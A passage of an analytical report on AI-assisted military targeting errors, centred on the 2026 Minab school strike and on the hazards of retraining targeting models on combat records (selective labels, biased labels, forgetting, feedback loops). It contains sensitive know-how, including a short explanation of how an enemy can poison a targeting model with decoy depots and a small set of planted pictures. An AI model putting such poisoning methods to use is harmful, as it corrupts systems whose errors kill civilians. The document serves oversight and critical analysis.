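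Investigators also need to find out why the analyst agreed with the software, which rerunning it doesn't explain. To test the interface, they can show the case to 40 analysts who have never seen it, half with the original screen and half with one that also gives the age of the database entry. If two analysts with the original screen ask for a new picture and twelve with the other screen do, the original screen contributed to the error. To test the procedure, investigators compare the written rules with the log to see whether anyone had a duty to check the entry and whether that person did so. To assess tempo, they compare the time the rules require with the time the analyst had. The rules may call for a 20-minute check of each site, but an analyst with 200 sites and an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and punishing him for skipping the check would not give the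 next analyst more time.

The remedy depends on the fault. A wrong entry needs correcting, a faulty model needs retraining, and a misleading screen needs redesigning. Commanders can rewrite a rule or enforce it, and an overloaded review needs more people or a shorter list. In this case, if developers retrain the truck detector but nobody corrects the entry, the market will stay on the list even if the new version recognises the farmers' trucks perfectly.

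Changing one thing at a time can mislead an investigator when either of two faults would have been enough to put a compound on the target list. Suppose a compound needs 50 points to make the list, and the program wrongly gives it 60 for a depot entry and 55 for military trucks at night. Correcting either fault alone leaves the compound on the list, so an investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither mattered. The investigator has to correct both together to see that they did.

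### What is known about Minab, and from whom

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children.

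Nobody outside the military can rerun the targeting process that led to this strike. Admiral Cooper ordered an investigation, but the Pentagon has not released the report, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to withhold it until after the elections. Anyone can check the satellite pictures, and a few people and companies have spoken on the record, but almost everything else about what happened inside the American targeting process comes from unnamed officials.

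In a letter of 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) listed the main failures and asked for a plan to prevent them from happening again. The senators acknowledged that they took their list from press reports, and they had not seen the investigation themselves, so their letter does not confirm what the unnamed officials said. Much of the press coverage also comes from two newsrooms, CNN and Bloomberg, whose work other outlets reprinted or summarized.

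### From naval base to target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Its separation from the base can be established without inside knowledge. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the separation to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school also had its own website.

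According to unnamed sources in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the target database, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but no one updated the database. At least two tools that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically lacked such a link.

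Connecting the tools would have sent the remark to the right database, but someone would still have had to act on it. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing it afterwards. If there are none, a remark in a connected system could go unanswered as easily as the one from 2019.

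The remark did not reach the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the database. Each site in it has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency assigned to keep its information current. One unnamed person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency assigned to the school was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

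Outdated targeting data was a familiar problem. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some American targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and updating the critical ones took more than a year. The New York Times reported that the DIA had historically given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

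In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), automates more of the work. The changeover is years late, and both systems are in use. The Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April 2026 and Bloomberg has read, still names MIDB as the authoritative source. It also describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces should not attack. An outdated entry could therefore put a school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the mistake.

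### Through Maven to the missiles

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times in March that the DIA's data still labeled the school building as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to the same people. Officers are supposed to verify old data with newer pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done this.

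Targeting officials were reportedly using seven-year-old imagery. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the painted playground were already there. A newer picture might have prompted a second look, but the old one should have shown much the same thing to anybody who compared it with the entry.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest account of what came next, from unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Staff fed the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. Preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they fitted an operation's aims had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but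 with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

A wrong classification could pass through such a system without any malfunction. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can have Maven generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station". If staff asked for the Guard's naval sites, a school wrongly classified as one would be on the list. Central Command did give the Guard's navy a high priority, but no public account explains how Maven ranked the school, or how much of that rank came from a model and how much from priorities that officers had set.

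Accounts also differ on the role of the language model Claude. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, whereas Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance. Investigators could settle this by rerunning the case, but because the Pentagon has been replacing Claude with other models, they would need someone to have kept a working copy of the version in use that day.

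In July, CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's targeting systems had contained warnings that some records for Iran were old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. It is unclear what the commanders saw. A general notice that many Iranian records were old is much easier to set aside than a warning about this particular building.

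There were still several chances to catch the error. Reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite pictures. A commander may also order "target vetting", in which officials examine disagreements about a site and any new imagery. Doctrine makes vetting optional, but one former intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". Central Command did vet its targets in some form, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether anyone began the optional process.

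The schedule made all of these checks harder. Unnamed officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise the roughly 1,000 first-day targets. The Post's sources added that hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the last weeks. Lack of time is only a partial explanation, however. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack, and the building had been separate from the base for about ten years. It was also a fixed site, so it would not have moved while someone checked a new image.

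The civilian harm team did not review the site either. The officials attributed this partly to the staff cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. A review may not have been enough, since it would have helped only if the reviewers had checked a source other than the faulty database.

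The missiles seem to have worked as intended. Evidence that they went astray would point to a guidance fault, but the reported findings place the error in the data behind the coordinates. The number of missiles is still disputed. The officials counted two, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three and says that after the first impact the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. A father waiting outside told the Post that further blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. If he is right, nobody could have assessed the first hit before the next one. But if the principal had time to move the pupils, investigators need to find out whether anyone was watching and could still have stopped the later missiles.

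### Human data or machine recommendations

Less than three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. These sources said the compilers had missed, or failed to record, signs that the site contained a school. Officials briefed on the inquiry likewise told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, also attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls this a human error.

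This account explains how a school came to be on a target list and how every later step could go wrong even with all the software working. But Albergotti's sources spoke before the 2019 remark became public, and at least one analyst had noticed the changes. Bad data alone also doesn't explain why officers relied on such an old entry for an attack they had weeks to plan.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can, and a simple internet search would have found the school. That may be true of software set up to run that search. The military was already using AI at Minab, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had given it this task.

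The officials involved in the investigation put more weight on the software, or at least on how people used it. They said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. This would explain why people skipped a check they might otherwise have made, but it cannot explain the wrong entry. The officials did not know why staff had this expectation, and it is unclear how many people shared it or whether any of them approved targets.

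Their account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because commanders who dismissed warnings about old records had already been told the records were old, with or without Maven. The accounts could both be true of different people if analysts relied on Maven to flag old records while their superiors overruled warnings from elsewhere. The remedies would differ, since an extra warning would help analysts who never received one but do little about commanders who were already ignoring warnings.

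A Palantir spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two unnamed people who know the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand tools such as Maven differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir could therefore be right about what it agreed to supply even if the investigators are right that staff expected more. A screen that doesn't make clear which checks the software has not done may encourage this misunderstanding, even if every component meets its specification.

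Just Security suggested in the spring that Maven might have "laundered" the old error, meaning that an outdated classification looked more trustworthy once it appeared in a modern system's output. Later reports of overreliance fit this idea but do not prove it. To test it, investigators would have to ask the reviewers what they thought Maven had checked, or repeat the review with the same entry on an ordinary list.

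Imagining the strike with one thing changed at a time helps to sort these claims. If someone had corrected the database entry and everyone had used Maven the same way, the school would almost certainly not have been a target. If the entry had stayed wrong but the military had worked without Maven, it is less clear whether the school would have been a target. Staff would have taken longer and might have produced a shorter list without the school. But the Guard's navy was a high priority, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The evidence so far suggests that outdated data was the root cause of the error, and that misplaced trust in Maven was one of several reasons nobody caught it.

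### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

This type of error can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times recalled in its report on Minab that the CIA, relying on outdated maps and poor methods, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Checks against military and intelligence databases didn't reveal the mistake because none of the databases listed the embassy at its actual address. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

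The original mistakes were different. At Belgrade the CIA got the location of a real organisation wrong, while at Minab the coordinates were right for the intended building but its description was out of date. The later failures were more alike, since people further along the process treated an earlier step as proof that somebody had checked.

Adding reviewers does little about this if they all depend on the same source. Suppose three reviewers check each target, and each misses one wrong entry in five. If they use separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one wrong entry in 125. But if they all consult the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same entries, and the combined rate could stay close to one in five. The analysts, lawyers and commanders who handled the Minab target may have provided much less protection than the same number of independent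 reviewers would have.

After Belgrade, CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee that database maintenance was basic to intelligence work but had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Twenty-one years later, the auditors described MIDB's deficiencies as "long-standing". One likely reason is that updating the entry for a site nobody plans to attack brings no visible benefit. The work becomes urgent when a war seems close, and by then there may not be time for it. The update for North Korea took more than a year, while the final planning for Iran took weeks.

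### What changed after Minab

The military had an early chance to look for similar errors. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the DIA would normally review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Unnamed sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it.

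A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because the agencies that would normally carry it out might have contributed to the error. That is a sound reason to keep the DIA from judging fault. But searching for other old entries near schools and clinics doesn't require deciding who was to blame, and the search could have started in the first week of March. The Post reported that the military was adding analysts to vet targets at about that time, but the military hasn't said whether they reviewed entries already in the database.

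Under an updated section of the April 2026 doctrine, a command should issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. A Joint Staff spokesperson called this a "key update", but the doctrine leaves target vetting optional, and there is no public evidence that Minab prompted the revision. In June the Pentagon also introduced a project with AI agents, similar to a proposal to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person.

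Moving from MIDB to MARS will not by itself correct old entries. Straight Arrow News names both databases as sources of the outdated intelligence described in CNN's report. If staff copy a wrong entry into a new system without checking it, the error becomes easier to share, and the entry may also get a more recent date.

The change closest to the apparent cause is in Maven. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to the Los Angeles Times, whose account of the change relies on one unnamed person. The addition does not prove that Maven was at fault, because a company can reasonably add a safeguard that its customer never ordered. It brings the software closer to what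 some staff had reportedly assumed it already did.

Nothing public shows how anyone tested the new functions. Suppose the database holds 10,000 sites, of which 50 have changed from military to civilian use. A tool catches some anomalies whether it finds 45 of these sites or only five. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,950, analysts will have nearly 500 false alarms to clear, which would take about 166 hours at 20 minutes each. If they are rushing to prepare 1,000 targets, they might start dismissing the flags without reading them.

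It is also unknown whether the functions can read the tool that held the 2019 remark, or only the database that lacked it. A check that compares MIDB with other copies of the same entry would have found nothing wrong with the school's entry. Palantir or the Pentagon could test this by running the Minab file, as it stood on 27 February, through the new version. They would also need to decide whether a flag stops a strike until someone resolves it, because commanders reportedly overrode the earlier warnings.

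The table sets out the breaks in the Minab case.

| Break | Evidence | Correction | Would retraining have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry still described a military site after the school opened | Public satellite pictures for the change of use; unnamed officials for the entry | Correct the entry and search for others like it | No. The entry was wrong before Maven used it |
| The 2019 remark did not reach the target database | Unnamed people in the Los Angeles Times | Connect the tools and oblige someone to answer each remark | No |
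| Maven recommended the site without anyone resolving the conflict | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence of a software fault | Compare each entry with current pictures and public sources | Only if a model already had the task of comparing them and did it badly |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old information | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Show which checks the software has not made, and train staff accordingly | No |
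| Commanders approved targets despite warnings about old records | Three unnamed sources in CNN's report | Hold the target until a named person has reviewed the record | No. A better warning could be overridden too |
| Staff had too little time to finalise targets | Unnamed officials; the total of more than 1,000 targets is public | Shorten the list, add reviewers or delay the strikes that can wait | No. Faster recommendations could lengthen the queue |
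| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Require a review that uses evidence from outside the target database | No |

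## Deciding what a system should learn from combat records

Retraining would have done little to prevent the strike on the school in Minab, but other errors do begin in a model, as when one mistook farmers' trucks for military ones. Wood and colleagues list the possibility of retraining in changing environments as one of the attractions of machine learning for decision support. Records of past strikes are a poor source of examples for retraining, though they are the obvious one, and some of their defects would remain even if everyone who kept them were honest and careful.

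### Outcomes that appear only after a strike

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the central difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if a judge releases him before trial. Its records therefore show outcomes only for people whom some judge thought safe to release, and a program that predicts well for them may predict badly for everyone else. Outcomes known only for the cases that someone acted on are called selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which arises because only some patients receive the test that settles whether they have a disease.

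Let X be the features of a site available to targeting software, such as its sheds, trucks and database entry. Let Y be 1 if the site is really military and 0 if it is civilian, and let A be 1 if the army strikes it and 0 otherwise. Planners want to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a site with these features is military. If the army investigates only the sites it has struck, planners can use its records to estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1), the probability that a site with these features is military given that the army chose to strike it.

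The two numbers differ whenever people choose targets using information the software lacks. Imagine 200 sites that the software cannot tell apart, of which 100 are depots and 100 are markets. Analysts who know the district reject 80 of the markets and 10 of the depots, and the army strikes the remaining 90 depots and 20 markets. Even a perfect record of those strikes would show that 82 per cent of the sites struck were military, although the figure for all 200 is 50 per cent. A model trained on the record would score the next such site at 0.82. In a district the analysts do not know, they could not weed out the markets, and half of the sites recommended at that score would be markets.

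Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by reweighting it. If the army struck one in four sites of some kind, each struck site counts four times, to represent itself and three that nobody examined. Each case gets the weight 1/P(A = 1 | X). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of entering the record, which is rarely true of selective labels. If analysts always reject buildings with a red cross on the roof, P(A = 1 | X) is zero, so the weight is undefined and the record contains no such buildings to reweight. The model will still produce a score for a hospital, but only by extrapolating from buildings that are not hospitals.

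Reweighting also fails for the 200 sites, although the army struck more than half of them. Each struck site gets a weight of 200/110, or about 1.8, which raises the counts of depots and markets in the same proportion and leaves the answer at 82 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that neither problem exists, so that every kind of case has a chance of selection and selection does not depend on unrecorded information that is relevant to the outcome.

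Later methods mostly work out how much remains unknown. Suppose a model recommends 400 sites, analysts approve 300 of them, and investigators find that 30 of those were civilian. The model's error rate is then between 7.5 per cent (30 of 400), if all 100 rejected sites were military, and 32.5 per cent (130 of 400), if all 100 were civilian. The gap of 25 percentage points is the share that analysts rejected, and a longer record of the same kind would not narrow it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining records from a randomised trial in which one group of decision-makers has AI advice and another does not. The trial can also measure exactly how much better or worse people decide with the advice. But the method assumes that a decision in one case does not change the outcome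 of another, and in a war a strike on one depot may cause the enemy to move shells into the next. It also assumes that someone knows the outcome wherever people did act.

In one respect the problem is easier in targeting than in bail or lending. A lender can't find out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan he never received, but a compound is a market or a depot whether or not anyone bombs it, and an analyst can often find out which from a newer picture. The army lacks outcomes for the sites it rejected mainly because nobody spends time checking them, so it could collect some of them with fairly little work if it kept a list of those sites.

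Before its 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, Israel's military had not kept records of intelligence that analysts examined and judged not to be a target, so it had no data with which to teach its algorithms what a non-target looks like. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), a largely admiring report by retired American officers, describes this limitation as well as a "virtuous cycle" in which algorithms found patterns in existing data and so became better at detecting similar targets. Such a cycle can make a system faster at finding things that resemble earlier targets without making it better at ruling out a house that resembles them by accident. Misztal, who worked on the report, told NPR in December 2023 that he hoped the military had since dealt with the problem, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

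The discarded rejections could have been used as training labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate and the county learns the outcomes of only those calls. Where staff investigated a kind of call less than 5 per cent of the time, the researchers used the staff's judgement as the label. On the real data this made little difference to measured performance. In a version with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, and testing on observed outcomes alone did not reveal the weakness. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but reviewers who all consult the same outdated database will agree even when it is wrong, and a model trained on their judgement would learn the error.

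### Eighty-seven mistakes filed as correct answers

Labels may be missing or false even for the cases that an army did act on. Suppose an army strikes 900 people whom its software marked as fighters, and the software was wrong about 90 of them. Because official records miss most harm to civilians, only three of those errors are recorded, and the developers label the other 897 people "fighter". Retraining then treats 87 errors as correct answers.

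Suppose, for example, that the 90 all had second-hand phones that fighters once owned, and that 30 of the real fighters had such phones too. The file lists 117 of these 120 people as fighters. The logarithmic penalty used in training is lowest when a group's score equals its share of positive labels, so training pushes the score for owners of such phones towards 117/120, or 0.975, although the true share of fighters is 30/120, or 0.25. The new version will therefore score the people whom the old one got wrong as almost certain to be fighters.

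Testing the new version against the same file would not expose this. A model that called all 900 people fighters would match 897 labels and score 99.7 per cent. A perfect model would correctly identify all 90 civilians, but 87 of those answers would contradict the file's labels and be counted as errors, so it would score only 90.3 per cent. Anyone who relied on this test would choose the worse model. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that, in general, nobody can detect biased labels from the recorded data alone. It recommends consulting experts in the subject and, in some cases, examining part of the data in much finer detail.

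Late labels can also make an update look better than it is. Inquiries are slow, so the newest version of a system has had the least time for its errors to be confirmed. If two versions each cause 50 wrong strikes, and the army confirms 10% of such errors within a month and 60% within a year, the year-old version will have 30 confirmed errors and the month-old version five. The update will seem to have removed five sixths of the errors, although both versions caused the same number. Counting only the errors confirmed within a month of each strike corrects for this, as long as inquiries have not become slower in the meantime.

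Some cases can never be labeled. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, for example, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predictions after cardiac arrest, found that models could perform about equally well on patients with known outcomes and still give drastically different predictions for the rest. An army that compared two retrained models only on confirmed cases could likewise overlook a large difference between them. Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the right advice on where to send forces may remain in dispute. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, observes that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

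### Rare errors, scoring by volume, and forgetting

Even with correct labels, ordinary training can leave the most important errors uncorrected, because it reduces the average penalty over all examples. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 routine pictures of vehicles and 20 pictures of ambulances. An adjustment to the model lowers the penalty on each routine picture by 0.001, a total of 100, and raises it on each ambulance picture by 2, a total of 40. The total penalty falls by 60, so training makes the adjustment. Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since getting all 20 ambulances wrong lowers it by 0.02 percentage points.

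A badly chosen measure of success can do similar damage across a whole organisation. If one version of a system proposes 100 targets a day, of which 90 are valid, and another proposes 250, of which 175 are valid, a commander who counts valid targets will prefer the second, even though it proposes 75 wrong targets a day and the first proposes ten. Counting approvals instead may not help. Approvals are convenient as labels because they are available without waiting for an inquiry, but they record only what an analyst accepted. If analysts are approving nearly everything because they have no time to check, a model trained on approvals will learn to propose whatever passes a hurried review.

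Some regressions occur because retraining erases skills that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with one adjustable number, w, can show how this happens. Suppose the penalty is (w − 1)² on old cases and (w − 3)² on new ones. After its original training, the model has w = 1 and a penalty of 0 on the old cases. If developers retrain it only on the new cases, w moves to 3 and the penalty on the old cases rises to 4. If they train it on both sets equally, w settles at 2, with a penalty of 1 on each.

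A real model has millions of weights or more, and some settings of those weights often suit both old and new examples. But training doesn't favour those settings unless it includes the old examples. If an army hurriedly retrains a detector on the enemy's new trucks, the detector may therefore become worse at recognising buses. The usual precaution is to mix old examples into each round of training, so someone must have kept them and must decide which are still relevant.

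### An enemy who responds

Enemies adapt to being watched, as the North Vietnamese did with their buckets of urine. Machine-learning researchers study a milder version called performative prediction, in which people change their behaviour in response to a model. Loan applicants, for example, may adjust their finances to suit a bank's scoring model. The bank can retrain the model on the new behaviour, wait for applicants to respond, and retrain again. Under some conditions, this process settles on a model that is the best one for the behaviour it causes.

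*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the main condition as a ratio, εβ/γ, which must be below 1. ε measures how far behaviour shifts when the model changes, β how strongly such a shift alters the training, and γ how steeply the penalty curves upward around the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the settling point by no more than this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, a distance of 8 falls to at most 4, then 2, then 1. At a ratio of 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds. The condition excludes cases where a small change in the model provokes a very large response, as when an enemy commander discovers that the software looks for convoys at night and moves all of them to daytime at once.

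Valdrighi and colleagues then show that selective labels can ruin the process even if nobody's behaviour changes. In their example, everyone who asks for a loan would repay it, but 90 per cent of applicants are of one type and 10 per cent are of another. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's. With complete records, training would set the number to zero and treat both groups alike. But a lender who starts with any higher setting lends only to the small group and sees that all of them repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model now gives the large group less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying. Later rounds will not correct this, because the lender never lends to that group. A targeting system could similarly become fixed on whatever kind of site its first version scored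 highest, if the army only collected confirmations from sites of that kind.

An enemy can also plant misleading examples, which engineers call data poisoning. A force that bombs a decoy depot of wooden trucks and empty sheds wastes a bomb. If it then records the decoy as a destroyed depot and trains a model on that record, later versions of the model may mistake farms with similar sheds for depots. A few planted examples can be enough to mislead a model. Fifty pictures are only 0.05 per cent of a collection of 100,000, but if they are among just 60 that show vehicles with a certain marking, they will largely determine what the model learns about that marking.

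False reports of civilian harm could poison a collection in the other direction, by teaching a model that real depots are harmless. An army therefore has a legitimate reason to examine outside claims before training on them, but leaving them all out would return the file to three errors out of 90. A sounder precaution is to record where each label came from and look for a second, independent source. Developers can then remove every label that came from a source that later proves unreliable.

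### Gospel and Lavender

Much of what the public has heard about errors in a targeting system comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and little of it is documented. Gospel is the main system for targeting buildings. According to NZ Herald, it draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms and searches a store of intercepted communications, satellite footage and social-media data that soldiers call "the pool". It produces coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An intelligence analyst vets these, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes the software as unlikely to be as sophisticated and autonomous as some reports suggested.

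In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that marks people, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social-media connections. At one point it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 men. Longreads (2024) quotes the article's passage on review, in which a source described officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

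The well-known 10 per cent error rate also comes from these officers. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90 per cent were accurate, and the army then approved the system for extensive use. If the officers described the check correctly, the choice of strikes did not distort the result, because the unit sampled people the software had marked rather than people the army had already killed. But the check could be no more reliable than the intelligence the unit compared the marks with, and nothing published indicates that the unit used the outcomes of strikes.

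An average can also hide large differences within the list. If 30,000 of the 37,000 marks were 95 per cent correct and the other 7,000 only 69 per cent, the whole list would still be 90 per cent correct. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 men wrongly marked. This figure does not measure how many people the army killed by mistake, because the public does not know how many of the marked men the army attacked, or how many other people died with them.

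The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the central claim in a written response to The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the reported system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that exceptional incidents are thoroughly investigated. The response contains no error rate and does not mention the reported sample.

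The military and the officers contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a fighter. Their accounts of review conflict less than they first appear to, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly consistent. It says such tools could be a useful starting point for targeting work if enough analysts then examined each recommendation. The important question is therefore whether enough analysts did so, which nobody outside the military can settle without the review logs.

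The public record also does not show that an error in Gaza ever led to retraining. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from mid-2024, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the models in operational use or tried to learn from strikes. It also repeats a claim by +972 that the army had stopped making damage assessments after attacks on junior militants. If that is true, the army would have had no outcome to learn from for many of these strikes. The author, Noah Sylvia, cautioned that outsiders cannot verify such claims without access to the systems, and a military might well keep its corrections secret.

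Later publications have added more about what the tools do than about how anyone corrects them. A yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, still relies on the investigative reports of 2023 and 2024, and describes Gospel and Lavender as aids for combining intelligence into target profiles. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz reported on internal military documents about another system, Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies targets on board Hermes drones. The documents are stronger evidence of the military's use of machine classification than anonymous testimony is, but they concern objects seen by a drone, not Lavender's error rate. It is still unknown whether Israel now keeps records of the targets it rejects, as Misztal hoped.

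### Choices for an overseer

Whoever approves a retraining plan can start by excluding unverified outcomes. In the example of the 900 strikes, this would remove most of the 87 false labels, but it would also remove most of the records and leave an unrepresentative sample. Deaths of well-known commanders are easy to confirm because their own side announces them, so a model trained on verified cases might learn far more about commanders than about men with second-hand phones.

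Valdrighi and colleagues offer a way to keep the unverified cases. Developers set a range for the probability that each one is positive, then train the system to guard against the worst possibility in that range. The possible error from one round of retraining depends on the share of unlabelled cases multiplied by the width of the range. If 90 per cent lack labels and the range is 0.2 wide, the product is 0.18, and labelling half of those cases would halve it. In a simulated lending problem, the method did almost as well as training with every label. An army would find it harder than a bank to justify a range, however. A bank can use earlier loans, but an army's enemy may have changed its habits since the last reliable count.

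Another choice is to give grave errors more weight. Counting each of the 20 ambulances 50 times would raise their total penalty in the earlier calculation from 40 to 2,000, and training would no longer make the change. The weight sets how many routine mistakes count as much as one attack on an ambulance, so a commander or a legal authority should choose it openly instead of leaving it to an engineer. Heavy weights also magnify bad labels, since a wrongly labelled picture would count 50 times too. Nor can they make up for errors that were not recorded as errors. Counting the three recorded mistakes 30 times each gives them the weight of 90, but the 87 false labels remain in the file and push the scores in the opposite direction.

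Checking a random sample of rejected recommendations takes more time but provides information missing from the file. Suppose analysts have rejected 2,000 sites. A separate team could draw 200 of them at random and examine each using newer pictures and sources that the first analysts did not use. At three hours per site, this would take 600 hours and give developers examples of non-targets, which Israel's algorithms lacked in 2021. The same team should check a sample of approved targets before any attack, when finding a mistake can still save someone. Some cases will remain doubtful. In its study of comatose patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard measures for cases with certain outcomes and relies on experts' judgement, which it treats as imperfect, for the others.

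The overseer can also correct the procedure and leave the model unchanged. Even when the fault is in the model, this is the safest choice if the labels are as bad as in the example, because retraining on them would make the model worse. However, it can greatly increase review time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The model's faults also remain, which may be tolerable for a few months while the sampled checks produce labels good enough for retraining.

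## Judging advice on where to send forces

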